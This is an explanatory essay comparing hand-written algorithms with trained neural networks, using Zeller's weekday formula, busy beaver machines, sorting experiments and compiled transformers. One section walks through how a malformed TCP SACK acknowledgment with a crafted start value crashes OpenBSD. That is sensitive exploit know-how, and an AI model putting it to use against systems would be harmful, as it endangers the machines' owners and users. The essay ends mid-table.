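# Why trained programs surprise their developers more than hand-written algorithms do

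## What does a developer write when a program is trained?

An algorithm is a definite series of steps that turns an input into an output, and a computer program is an algorithm in a form that a machine can run. For most of the history of computing, programmers worked out the steps themselves and typed them in. In machine learning, a developer instead collects examples or sets up a scoring rule, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside a general-purpose program until it scores well. Most current AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are made this way. Their developers often find abilities and habits in them that nobody asked for, which rarely happens to someone who writes a sorting routine by hand.

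People have used both routes for one small task, finding the day of the week for a date in the Gregorian calendar.

### The written program

The German mathematician Christian Zeller published a formula for the task in 1882. A tutorial on a programming website, Project Nayuki's *Zeller’s congruence*, derives a modern version term by term. With its parts named, the function looks like this:

```python
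def weekday(year, month, day):
    if month < 3:
        year, month = year - 1, month + 12
    leap_days = year//4 - year//100 + year//400
    month_shift = (13*(month - 3) + 12) // 5
    return (year + leap_days + month_shift + day) % 7
```

The sign `//` divides and drops the remainder, `%` keeps only the remainder, and the answer 0 means Sunday.

Each line has a reason. January and February count as the end of the previous year so that the leap day falls on the year's last day and doesn't shift the start of any month. An ordinary year has 365 days, or 52 weeks and one day, so the same date moves forward one weekday each year, which is why the sum includes the year number itself. Leap years add another day every four years, except in century years that aren't divisible by 400.

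The month term looks more arbitrary. From March onward, month lengths run 31, 30, 31, 30, 31 and then repeat, so each full five-month cycle has 153 days. A line with slope 153/5, shifted slightly and rounded down, therefore gives the number of days from 1 March to the start of any later month. Only remainders after division by 7 matter here, so 13 can replace 153. The 12 includes an offset that ties the count to one date whose weekday is known.

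The function treats 1 January 2000 as the first day of month 13 of 1999. The sum is 1999 + 484 + 28 + 1 = 2512, and dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 6, which correctly gives Saturday. Someone who understands the function can also predict what a change would do before running it. For example, typing 7 in place of 12 lowers the month term by one, so every answer comes out a day early.

### The trained program

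In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the same task to compare it with one whose weights a language model had written directly. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called *weights*, adds up the products and passes the result on. The weekday network takes the date as 83 numbers, passes them through layers of 64 and 192 units that replace negative sums with zero, and outputs seven numbers, one for each day of the week. The largest marks the answer. The network has 19,207 weights, counting the constant that each unit adds to its sum. The same arrangement of units would compute something else if the weights were different.

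The researchers wrote that arrangement, called the *architecture*. They also wrote the data set, which paired each of the about 73,000 dates from 1900 to 2099 with its correct weekday. They held back 7,000 of these dates for checking.

They also chose a *loss function*, cross-entropy, which turns the network's outputs into a single number that is high when the outputs are bad. A standard formula converts the seven outputs into probabilities, and the loss for a date is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability on the correct day. The loss is ln 7, about 1.95, if the network spreads its probability evenly over the week, and about 0.11 if it puts 90 percent on the right day.

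The remaining ingredient is the update rule, nearly always some form of *gradient descent*. Training starts from random weights. For a small batch of dates, the computer works out how steeply the loss *L* would rise if each weight *w* increased a little, and then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The *learning rate* *η*, which the developer picks, sets the length of the step. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used Adam, a common variant that adapts the step for each weight to that weight's recent gradients, and ran 30,000 steps. They did not know beforehand which settings would do best. They tried three learning rates, two network widths and two settings of a penalty on large weights, and kept the combination with the best score on held-back dates. At no point did anyone decide what the five-thousandth weight should be, or whether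 the network should count leap days at all. (It gets nearly every held-back date right and most dates in other centuries wrong.)

Developers train large language models the same way, but at far greater scale and in stages. In *pretraining*, the data set is an enormous body of text. The network outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The loss is again cross-entropy, which is low when the network gave a high probability to the word or fragment that actually follows. Later stages adjust the same weights further.

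Some of those stages use *reinforcement learning*, in which the developer supplies a score for outputs, called the reward, and doesn't have to supply correct outputs. In the weekday example, the computer would draw a day at random according to the network's probabilities, a checker would return 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the update would make rewarded draws more probable. A score of 0 doesn't indicate which day was correct. The method suits tasks where a good result is easier to recognize than to write down, such as winning a game or producing code that passes a set of tests.

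### What the developer understands

The developer who wrote the weekday function understands the program itself, while those who trained the weekday network understand the process that produced it. They can explain why they chose the loss and what a larger learning rate does, but they cannot explain the individual weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a similar account of the company's own work, in which researchers design the rules of training and the specific behaviors emerge from that training.

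Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, calls this "creation without understanding" and concedes that the phrase exaggerates. People build neural networks on purpose and know exactly what each unit computes, but in practice they cannot work out the behavior of the whole network from its units. By contrast, a person can follow a rule-based program step by step and see what each step is for. Havlík argues that randomness is not the main difference, since a network with fixed weights in principle gives the same output for the same input every time.

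The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, compares the operations people perform with programs, following the physicist Percy Bridgman's idea that a concept amounts to the operations people perform with it. Running a trained network is much like running any other program, since a machine carries out a long list of instructions on some data. Constructing one is plainly different. The difference is less clear for understanding and verifying, because large ordinary programs are also hard to understand and verify. A proof method that works for a few lines of code does not carry over to a compiler (the software that translates source code for the machine). One can trace either kind of program instruction by instruction, but the trace of a large program does not help a human reader much. Petricek still thinks networks are harder,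 partly because the number of paths through which data can flow grows exponentially with the number of layers. The difference that holds up best is that somebody chose every line and constant of an ordinary program, so there is, or once was, a person who could explain it. To explain a weight, one would have to go back through the whole course of training.

Even the origin of a program's contents doesn't sharply separate written programs from trained ones. Millersville University's *Calendar Algorithms*, another derivation of Zeller's formula, reports that two constants in the month term can come from fitting a line to the data, which is a very small piece of machine learning inside a written program. But a developer has only two such constants to check, against only twelve months.

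People can also come to understand a program after it is trained. OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights forced to zero, and isolated a handful of connections that choose the closing quotation mark for a piece of text in Python code. These connections detect which mark opened the text and copy it to the end, as a programmer would have done. Some neural networks can also be proved correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a network with hand-written weights gives the right weekday for every date from 1600 through 2399. A programmer who writes an algorithm already has an explanation of how it works, but someone has to find one for a trained program, and for large models researchers have so far found only fragments.

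From here on, a *written program* is one whose author chose each step, either in source code or directly in a network's weights. A *trained program* is a neural network whose weights were set by an optimization process, based on scores for the network's outputs.

### Specification and intention

Calling a behavior wrong, or merely unrequested, requires a record of what somebody requested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* distinguishes intentions from specifications. An intention is a state of mind outside the computer, such as a phone user's wish for an app that blocks annoying calls from call centers. A specification lists what the system must do, such as keep a blacklist of call-center numbers, update it every few days and refuse any call from a number on it. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner's criterion that a description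 becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction" over an artifact, so that if the artifact doesn't match the description, the artifact is at fault.

To compare written and trained programs, we can use slightly narrower definitions. A *specification* states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The *intention* is what the developer wants, including whatever the specification leaves out. For example, the filter can meet its specification and still annoy the user by letting through a call center with a new number.

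The weekday task is unusually well specified. The calendar rules and one date with a known weekday determine the right answer for every date. They leave the choice of algorithm open, since a program could also count forward or back one day at a time from Saturday, 1 January 1600, which would be slow but correct. The optimizer that trained the weekday network used a loss on examples from two centuries, not the calendar rules. A developer who wanted the network to handle the whole calendar would also have wanted correct answers outside those centuries, which the loss did not measure.

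### Three kinds of surprise

A usable definition of surprise comes from artificial life, the field that builds lifelike behavior in software and robots. In 1999, *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* and a longer journal article, "Design, Observation, Surprise!", both by Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, proposed a test for when researchers may call a behavior emergent. The designer must have built the system by describing local interactions in one language, L1. An observer who fully knows that design must describe the system's overall behavior in a different language, L2. The causal link between the local interactions and the overall behavior must not be obvious to this observer.

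Their clearest case is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. On a white cell it paints the cell black and turns right; on a black cell it paints the cell white and turns left. After thousands of moves it starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip that runs off in one direction forever. Nothing in the two rules suggests a highway. A wall-following robot fails the test if its designer gave it one routine for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles, since anyone who knows the two routines can see what they will do together. Simulated flocks of birds passed in 1987 but arguably no longer do, because the technique became common in computer graphics. Surprise therefore depends on what the observer knows and on how much work it takes to see how the rules produce the behavior.

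Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, applied the test to neural networks that sort patterns into classes. Here L1 is the language of units, connections and weights, and L2 is the language of inputs and classes. These networks pass the test because an observer who has every weight still cannot predict the response to a new pattern without doing the computation. Ronald and Sipper also remark that when simulated evolution produces a robot's controller, the score guiding the process is usually written in L2. The loss for the weekday network is written in L2 too, and this may be the most useful point the test brings out. A programmer has to work out the L1 instructions that will achieve a goal stated in L2, whereas a developer who trains a network writes the goal in L2, as a loss, and the optimizer produces the L1 description.

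The test is too broad a measure of surprise, though. Ronald and Sipper imagine an engineer whose evolved cleaning robot picks up 72 percent of the litter it finds. The engineer stays amazed at the robot even though it works as designed and achieves what the engineer was aiming for. It is more useful to define a *surprise* narrowly, as behavior that the developers did not expect, given what they knew of the program, its specification and its training. Ronald and colleagues suggest that experimenters write down their expectations in advance, which would help to check whether a behavior meets this definition.

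Surprises in this sense come in three kinds. A *defect* is a violation of the program's specification. For example, the language model that wrote weights for the weekday network set one constant to 4 instead of 5, and every date came out a day off. An *unforeseen consequence*, such as the ant's highway, follows from the program's rules, but the author had not worked it out. An *unrequested competence or habit* is something the program can do, or tends to do, that the specification never mentioned. Ronald and Sipper give a mild and welcome example, in which neural networks for reading characters coped surprisingly well with noisy input, which helped them into commercial products. If the specification had required noise tolerance, the same behavior would have counted as meeting it.

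### The claim to be tested

The claim is that developers of trained programs encounter more surprises than developers of hand-written ones, especially abilities and habits they didn't ask for, because an optimizer rather than a person chose the program's steps.

Something other than training could explain the difference. A sorting routine is a few lines long and has a complete specification, so comparing it with a network of billions of weights changes the size, the task and the method at once. Large hand-written programs may surprise their developers far more than a sorting routine does. The cause could also be the neural network itself, in which case a network with hand-written weights should be just as surprising. Or the cause could be the tasks, since people tend to train programs when they cannot say exactly what they want, only, as Ronald and Sipper put it, "I will recognize it when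 I see it". A vague enough request might produce surprises however the program was made.

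## Do hand-written algorithms surprise their authors?

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. In the last note, reprinted on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, she warned against exaggerating the machine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If a program does only what its author ordered, a hand-written program should never surprise its author.

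Lovelace herself was more careful. In an earlier note she imagined people making up arbitrary formulas and running them on the engine, which would give them numbers they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected this to be little more than an amusement. Her last note also contains what many people call the first published computer program, a table of operations for computing the Bernoulli numbers (a sequence of fractions that appears in many formulas). The University of Oxford's *Ada Lovelace* (2020) recreates the program in a modern language and corrects mistakes in operations 4 and 24. Operation 4 divides two quantities the wrong way round, perhaps through a printer's error. Plus Magazine's *Analysing Ada continued* points out that Lovelace and Babbage had no working engine to test the program on.

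About a century later, the British mathematician Alan Turing answered a version of her remark, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency". He blamed his own haste, saying he would assume that the voltages in two places were the same, forget he had assumed it, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment. He also argued that a program's result can surprise even a person who knows every rule, because somebody still has to work out what follows from the rules. Philosophers and mathematicians, he thought, tend to assume wrongly that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once.

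*What got lost in translation*, a University of Birmingham essay, objects that Turing replaced Lovelace's point about originating with one about surprise. The objection is fair, and Turing's reply doesn't refute what Lovelace wrote, because a misprinted division can surprise its author without originating anything. But surprise is the relevant notion for comparing written and trained programs.

Turing also described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-digit number, it replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the challenge was for people who saw only the replies. Turing had the program and could have worked out any reply by hand. It is harder to say how much someone can foresee by reading a program's full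 text without running it.

### What short programs can do

The *halting problem* is to determine from a program's code whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure gives the right answer for every program (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

To prove this, suppose a checker takes any program's text and an input, and always reports correctly whether the program would stop on that input. A programmer could then use it to write a contrary program, which takes a program's text and calls the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the checker reports that it would, the contrary program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops. Given its own text, the contrary program stops exactly when the checker reports that it won't, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

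In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result. *Rice's theorem* covers any property of a program's input-output behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as giving the right weekday for every date. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property, because the same procedure would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program P stops, one would write a new program that first runs P, throws away its output, and then works out weekdays correctly. The new program gives right weekdays only if P stops. (The theorem doesn't cover properties of the text itself, such as the number of lines.)

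Both results rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they still allow proofs about particular ones. The weekday function based on Zeller's formula clearly stops, because it has no loops. The weekday network always stops too, since it does the same number of multiplications for every date, so something else must make it hard to understand.

Even short programs can be unpredictable. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game for *Turing machines*, the very simple imaginary computers that Turing had used in his proof. Such a machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states, and for each state and symbol, a rule fixes what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. The busy beaver number *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with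 *n* states takes when it starts from a tape of zeros. A machine still running after *S*(*n*) steps would never halt, so anyone who knew *S*(*n*) could settle the halting problem for all *n*-state machines starting from that tape. Therefore, no program can compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*.

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state champion in 1989. This is the whole program:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
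|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, state B | write 1, go left, state C |
| B | write 1, go right, state C | write 1, go right, state B |
| C | write 1, go right, state D | write 0, go left, state E |
| D | write 1, go left, state A | write 1, go left, state D |
| E | halt | write 0, go left, state A |

The machine halts only if it reads a 0 in state E. It is in state E on its seventh step, but the cell holds a 1, so it continues. It first reads a 0 in that state on step 47,176,870, and halts.

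People were bad at guessing how long a machine with so few rules could run before halting. According to the timeline in bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870*, which announced the eventual proof, the best lower bound for five states was 79 in 1964. The winner of a contest in Dortmund later raised it to 134,467, and Marxen and Buntrock's machine then raised it again. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value of 107, predicted that nobody would ever prove that their machine's run was the maximum.

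A contributor known as mxdys published the proof in 2024, after two years of work by an online collaboration. The proof, described in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), uses a program written inside the proof checker Coq. The program lists 181,385,789 five-state machines, enough to cover all the possibilities, and decides whether each one halts. General-purpose tests settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of those 13 runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ apparently chaotic steps before it settles into a repeating pattern.

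Nobody wrote these machines, so they may not be representative of hand-written algorithms. They came from a complete list of possible programs, and Blanchard and colleagues call them "non-human-engineered algorithms". A programmer picks steps because they do something useful, which excludes nearly everything on that list. But people have also deliberately written small programs without being able to tell what they would do. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that goes through the even numbers in order and halts if it finds one above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that there is no such number. The machine's builders chose every rule, and a proof checker confirmed that the rules do this job, but at the time of the paper nobody knew whether the machine would ever halt.

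A Turing machine with only six states, called Antihydra, poses a similar problem. It starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces *x* with 3*x*/2 if *x* is even and with (3*x* − 1)/2 if it is odd, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts only if at some point there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A rough probability argument suggests this is extremely unlikely, but nobody has proved that it never happens, and the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* lists the six-state busy beaver value as unsolved.

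### Defects that lasted for decades

Most programmers don't write code that depends on open problems in number theory. Their surprises are mainly defects, some of which stay hidden for a long time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, until a language model found it.

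The defect is in the code for TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. TCP numbers the data a computer sends so that the receiver can report what has arrived. At first a receiver could acknowledge only an unbroken run from the beginning. An extension called SACK (selective acknowledgment), which OpenBSD has supported since 1998, lets it acknowledge later ranges as well. The sending computer keeps a list of holes, which are ranges it has sent but the receiver hasn't acknowledged. For example, if it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the only hole is 11 to 14. When a new acknowledgment arrives, the code shrinks or deletes any hole the new range covers. It also adds a hole at the end of the list if the range starts beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far.

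The crash comes about as follows:

1. The code checks that the end of the acknowledged range is plausible, but it doesn't check the start. This is normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10.
2. The code adds a new hole by attaching it to the last one in the list. If it has just deleted the only hole, there is nothing to attach to, and it writes to an invalid address and crashes the machine.
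3. This looks impossible. The range would have to start at or below the beginning of the hole, so that the code deletes the hole, and also above the highest acknowledged byte, so that the code adds another. In the example, the start would have to be at most 11 and also more than 20.
4. Sequence numbers have 32 binary digits and wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion. The code compares two of them by subtracting and looking at the sign of the result, as a number between −2³¹ and 2³¹ − 1. That works if the two numbers are less than 2³¹ apart, as they always are in real traffic.
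5. Because the code never checks the start, an attacker can set it to 2³¹ + 19. Subtracting 11 gives 2³¹ + 8, which is too big for the format and wraps around to a negative number, so the start counts as below the hole. Subtracting 20 gives 2³¹ − 1, which just fits and is positive, so the start also counts as above byte 20. Both comparisons come out true, and the machine crashes.

A programmer could explain every line of this code, and each line works for ordinary traffic. The defect depends on two gaps that are harmless separately, plus an input that no computer would send in normal use. This resembles Turing's account of his own surprises, in which he failed to check an assumption and then forgot he had made it.

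Later changes can also make an old assumption dangerous. Carlini and colleagues found a second example in FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video. Its decoder for one common format keeps a table of which slice of the picture each block belongs to, and since 2003 the code has used the value 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 of them, so that one is numbered 65,535. The decoder then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside its memory. The marker became a security flaw only in 2010, when somebody reorganized the code. Human reviewers and automated tests that feed the library millions of random files then missed it for 16 years.

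Carlini and colleagues reported thousands more serious vulnerabilities, but left nearly all of them undescribed because they were still unpatched. Professional reviewers had checked 198 of the reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases. Large hand-written programs often surprise their developers, but a crash on a malformed message, as in OpenBSD, is very different from an ability that nobody gave the program.

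### Do sorting algorithms have hidden abilities?

Sorting routines are the usual example of code without surprises, so hidden abilities in them would count heavily against the premise. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, report "unexpected competencies" in three of the best-known ones. They used sorting as a simple model of how a tadpole's misplaced facial features move to roughly the right positions as it becomes a frog.

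They began by rewriting the algorithms. Ordinary bubble sort goes through a list again and again and swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order. Insertion sort takes one item at a time and moves it left to its place among those already sorted. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item and puts it next in line. In each case a single program controls the whole list. In the "cell-view" versions, every number is a cell that runs its own copy of the rules, in parallel with all the others:

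- A bubble-sort cell swaps with a neighbor on either side if the two are out of order.
- An insertion-sort cell swaps with a larger left-hand neighbor once everything to its left is in order.
- A selection-sort cell has a target position, at first the far left. It swaps with the cell there if that cell's number is larger, and otherwise its target moves one place to the right.

The researchers then froze some of the cells so that they never started a swap. Other cells could still move a "movable" frozen cell, but not an "immovable" one. The cell-view versions ended up with fewer errors (numbers smaller than the one before them) than the ordinary versions. Cell-view bubble sort averaged 0, 0.8 and 2.64 errors with one, two and three movable frozen cells. Cell-view selection sort did worst with movable frozen cells, with up to 13.24 errors, but best with immovable ones, with at most 2.91.

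The more striking claims concern two behaviors that nobody programmed. Zhang and colleagues call the first *delayed gratification*, in which a list becomes less sorted for a while and then more sorted than before. They measure sortedness as the share of numbers that are larger than their left-hand neighbor. If sortedness falls by *f* and then rises by *r*, the score is (*r* − *f*)/*f*. The average score for cell-view bubble sort rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. For insertion sort it rose from 1.1 to 1.19, and selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues argue that the increase rules out random wandering, and that the algorithms backtrack more when they meet obstacles.

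Most of the effect appears without obstacles, however, and the researchers' measure of sortedness can produce it. For example, the list 2, 4, 1, 3 has one break in its order, between 4 and 1. Bubble sort may swap those two, giving 2, 1, 4, 3, which has two breaks. Two more swaps remove both. On the researchers' measure, the list got worse before it got better, with a delayed gratification score of 1. But if we count all the pairs in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbors, the count goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. Swapping two out-of-order neighbors always lowers this count by exactly one, with or without frozen cells, and bubble sort and insertion sort make no other kind of swap. On this equally natural measure, neither algorithm ever moves away from its goal. The rise from 0.24 to 0.37 is therefore not evidence of a detour, though it still needs an explanation.

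The evidence for the other behavior, clustering, is stronger. Zhang and colleagues randomly gave each cell one of two algorithms and tracked how often neighboring cells had the same one. The rate was 0.5 at the start and end but higher in between, even though no cell's rules refer to its neighbor's algorithm. As a control, they also ran lists in which the two labels stood for identical algorithms.

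| Mixture | Peak with different algorithms | Peak with identical algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The difference is statistically clear but modest, between 0.04 and 0.12. Zhang and colleagues also offer an ordinary explanation. Selection sort takes about 1,100 swaps to sort a list, against about 2,450 for bubble sort and 2,480 for insertion sort, so selection-sort cells reach their places earlier and are next to each other until the rest catch up. To test this, they used lists with repeated values, where cells with the same number can stay together after sorting. As the speed explanation predicts, clusters lasted to the end in the two mixtures that included selection sort, but not in the mixture of bubble sort and insertion sort, which are about equally fast.

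The clustering is therefore a real surprise, but it occurred in a program the researchers had just written. An ordinary sorting routine has one controller and one algorithm, so it has no groups to cluster. The experiment shows that even a few simple rules can have effects their authors didn't expect, and Zhang and colleagues agree that everything that happens in it follows from the rules ("There is no magic here"). It is poor evidence that familiar sorting code has abilities nobody had noticed.

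### Bubble sort with faulty comparisons

Bubble sort is a better example of an unrequested competence, and the algorithm does not have to be rewritten to show it. In *Beyond efficiency*, Ackley (2013) sorted 1,000 shuffled decks of 52 cards with bubble sort, quicksort and merge sort, while 10 percent of the comparisons between cards gave a random answer. He scored each result by adding up every card's distance from its proper place, so a perfect deck scores 0 and a fully reversed one 1,352. Bubble sort made far smaller errors than the other two, which are much faster on long lists.

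In a harsher test, the comparison also repeated its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's average error rose to nearly 90, while quicksort's was above 550 and merge sort's above 650. (A randomly shuffled deck scores about 900.) What makes the fast methods fast also makes them more vulnerable to wrong answers. Quicksort divides the cards into two groups by comparing each with one chosen card, and never again compares cards from different groups, so a single wrong answer can leave a card far from its place for good. Bubble sort compares neighbors repeatedly, so a later pass can correct many of the mistakes. It also moves a card only one place at a time, so the remaining mistakes do little damage.

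Slowness alone doesn't give this protection. The blog anirudhajith reports a similar experiment on lists of 100 numbers with noisy comparisons, in which bubble sort came third out of eight methods, ahead of quicksort and merge sort. Selection sort and insertion sort, which are also slow on long lists, came last. Bubble sort's advantage also shrinks if the fast methods repeat their comparisons. In Ackley's basic test, quicksort and merge sort became competitive when he repeated each comparison six times and took the most common answer, though in the harsher test even those versions had errors above 250.

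Bubble sort can cope with faults, although nobody designed it to. The usual specification of sorting requires the same items in order and assumes that comparisons are correct. The unplanned ability is narrow, since bubble sort still only sorts, but under worse conditions than its users had in mind.

### Common and rare surprises

Hand-written programs often contain defects, which can remain in large programs for decades despite careful review. Programs with loops or interacting parts also commonly have consequences their authors did not foresee. The behavior of Langton's ant, the five-state champion and the clustering cells follows from a few rules that their discoverers knew completely.

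Unrequested abilities are much rarer, and the examples here stay close to the requested task. This makes sense because a programmer who writes the steps for sorting has no reason to include those that another task would need. But these abilities may seem rare partly because programmers test whether a routine meets its specification, and few run experiments to find out what else it does. Zhang and colleagues concede that even their small system may do things they didn't know to test for. Still, students and engineers have used the standard sorting routines for decades, and they would probably have noticed an ability as far from sorting as translation is from arithmetic.

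## Does the surprise come from the neural network or from how its weights were found?

A sorting routine differs from a trained network both in its form, source code instead of weights, and in where its steps came from. These differences usually go together, but some programs have only one of them:

| | An author chose the steps | An optimizer found the program |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Sorting routines, the weekday function | Programs found by exhaustive search, evolved programs |
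| Network weights | Compiled transformers, networks whose weights a language model wrote | Trained networks |

Networks with hand-written weights are a test of whether the surprise comes from the network itself. If it comes from the optimizer instead, source code that an optimizer found should be surprising too, even though people can read it.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

One way to write weights is to compile them from ordinary code, as Lindner, Kramár and colleagues did in *Tracr* (2023). Their compiler turns programs in a small language called RASP into transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a row of numbers for each position in its input, and its layers update these rows in turn. *Attention* layers carry information from one position to another, and the layers between them process each position separately. RASP's operations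 match these two kinds of layer.

A RASP program for sorting a list of distinct numbers is four lines long. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, and then moves the number there. The compiler works out which operations depend on which and what values each can produce. It turns every operation into a ready-made block of weights, assigns the blocks to layers in a workable order, reserves separate slots in the rows for each variable, and fills in the weight matrices. The resulting transformer sorts the list, and its author can explain every weight.

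Lindner and colleagues then used gradient descent to change this network. They froze the compiled weights and trained one extra matrix that squeezes the rows into fewer numbers. The loss penalized wrong outputs and any departure from the original values at each layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The compiled network records a number's destination by switching on one of several slots, but the compressed one seems to store it as a single value. The change is harmless, but the researchers hadn't asked for it, and they could trace it only because they had the original network for comparison.

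*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to programs with loops. One of these programs determines whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones by moving along the string one position per layer and flipping a bit at every 1. The compiled transformers were right on every test. Shaw and colleagues also trained transformers in the usual way on strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. The trained transformers correctly classified some longer strings, but failed on strings with more ones than any in training. A transformer can therefore represent a general solution that training doesn't find.

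More information helped in another experiment, where the optimizer received the value of every variable at every step of the hand-written program and had to set only the layers that work on one position at a time. The trained network worked on longer strings too when the program referred to "the digit to the left", but it failed on them when the program referred to positions by number, because no example had involved position 21. Shaw and colleagues prove more generally that if someone could delete a rule from the program, or a condition from a rule, without changing any result on the training data, then those data don't determine all the weights, even with the step-by-step records.

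### Networks that a language model wrote

The weekday network with hand-written weights is one of 15 such networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined. For each network, a language model received a plain-language specification and a fixed architecture, then wrote a short Python program that set every weight without using data or training. The tasks included checking card numbers, reading Roman numerals, detecting check in chess and finding shortest paths. The researchers proved that 12 of the networks give the exact answer for every input in a stated domain. These 12 include the weekday network, which had one wrong constant that the researchers corrected before the proof. They also proved that an income tax network stays within $1.90 of the right amount. The other two tasks involve noisy signals and have no exact answer.

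The proofs have to account for rounding. Computers commonly run networks in float32, a number format that keeps 24 binary digits, so long sums can pick up small errors that even depend on the order of addition. But float32 represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) exactly. If the weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms entering each unit never add up to more than 2²⁴, no rounding occurs in any order. (Short binary fractions such as 1/4 also work, after rescaling.) In the weekday network this total never exceeds about 1.3 million, so running the network gives the exact result. Running it on every possible input, which took eight seconds, therefore amounts to a proof.

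There are 10¹⁶ sixteen-digit card numbers, too many to try one by one. A valid card number satisfies the *Luhn checksum*, which doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up to get a total that must end in 0. Only that total matters inside the written network, and it lies between 0 and 144. The certifying program built card numbers digit by digit and merged those that led to the same internal state, which left 145 states to check.

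The shortest-path network takes a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges of given lengths, and finds every node's distance from a starting node. It gives the starting node a closeness score of 4,096 and every other node a score of 0. In each round, a node's new score is the largest of its current score and each neighbor's score minus the length of the edge between them. After enough rounds, a node's distance is 4,096 minus its score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked that the network picks the larger value in all of the roughly 17 million combinations that can arise. They then argued by induction on the rounds that the network works for graphs of any size.

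The same argument predicts where the network fails. A score can't fall below 0, so the network reports every distance above 4,096 as 4,096. On a chain of edges of length 1, it should be right at 4,096 and wrong at 4,097. With edges of length 5, the first wrong node should be number 820, since 5 × 819 is 4,095 and 5 × 820 is 4,100. Both predictions were correct. Before the proof, the researchers had described the network in their notebook as "exact at all sizes", and the network had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes. Those tests used edges no longer than 5, so they could not have reached a distance of 4,097.

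So hand-written weights can surprise people, but the defect in this case is a familiar kind. The constant 4,096, much like the "no slice yet" marker in FFmpeg, was large enough for every case anyone tried. Ordinary testing misses other defects too. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately changed single weights, random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network give wrong answers.

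On familiar tasks, the language model might have been recalling published solutions, so the researchers generated 30 new specifications at random, including calendars with weeks of up to ten days. They gave each one to a fresh session of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model was not allowed to run its network before submitting it, and only the first submission counted. The researchers proved that 25 of the 30 networks were exact. The other five, all for tax schedules, were off by at most 11 cents on whole-dollar incomes up to $2 million.

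### Training the same architectures

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks on ten of the tasks. They used the same architectures, or versions four times as wide, and tuned the settings for each task. The table gives the percentage of right answers, with ranges over repeated runs.

| Test | Written weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Card checksum (guessing gives 50) | 100 | 49.3–51.0 |
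| Weekdays outside 1900–2099 (guessing gives 14.3) | 100 | 0.6–15.4 |
| Roman numerals from 1,000 up, after training on 1–999 | 100 | 0 |
| Distances in 30 × 30 mazes, after training on 10 × 10 | 100 | 0.005–0.15 |
| Check in chess | 100 | 88.9–89.1 |
| Sudoku validity | 100 | 100 |

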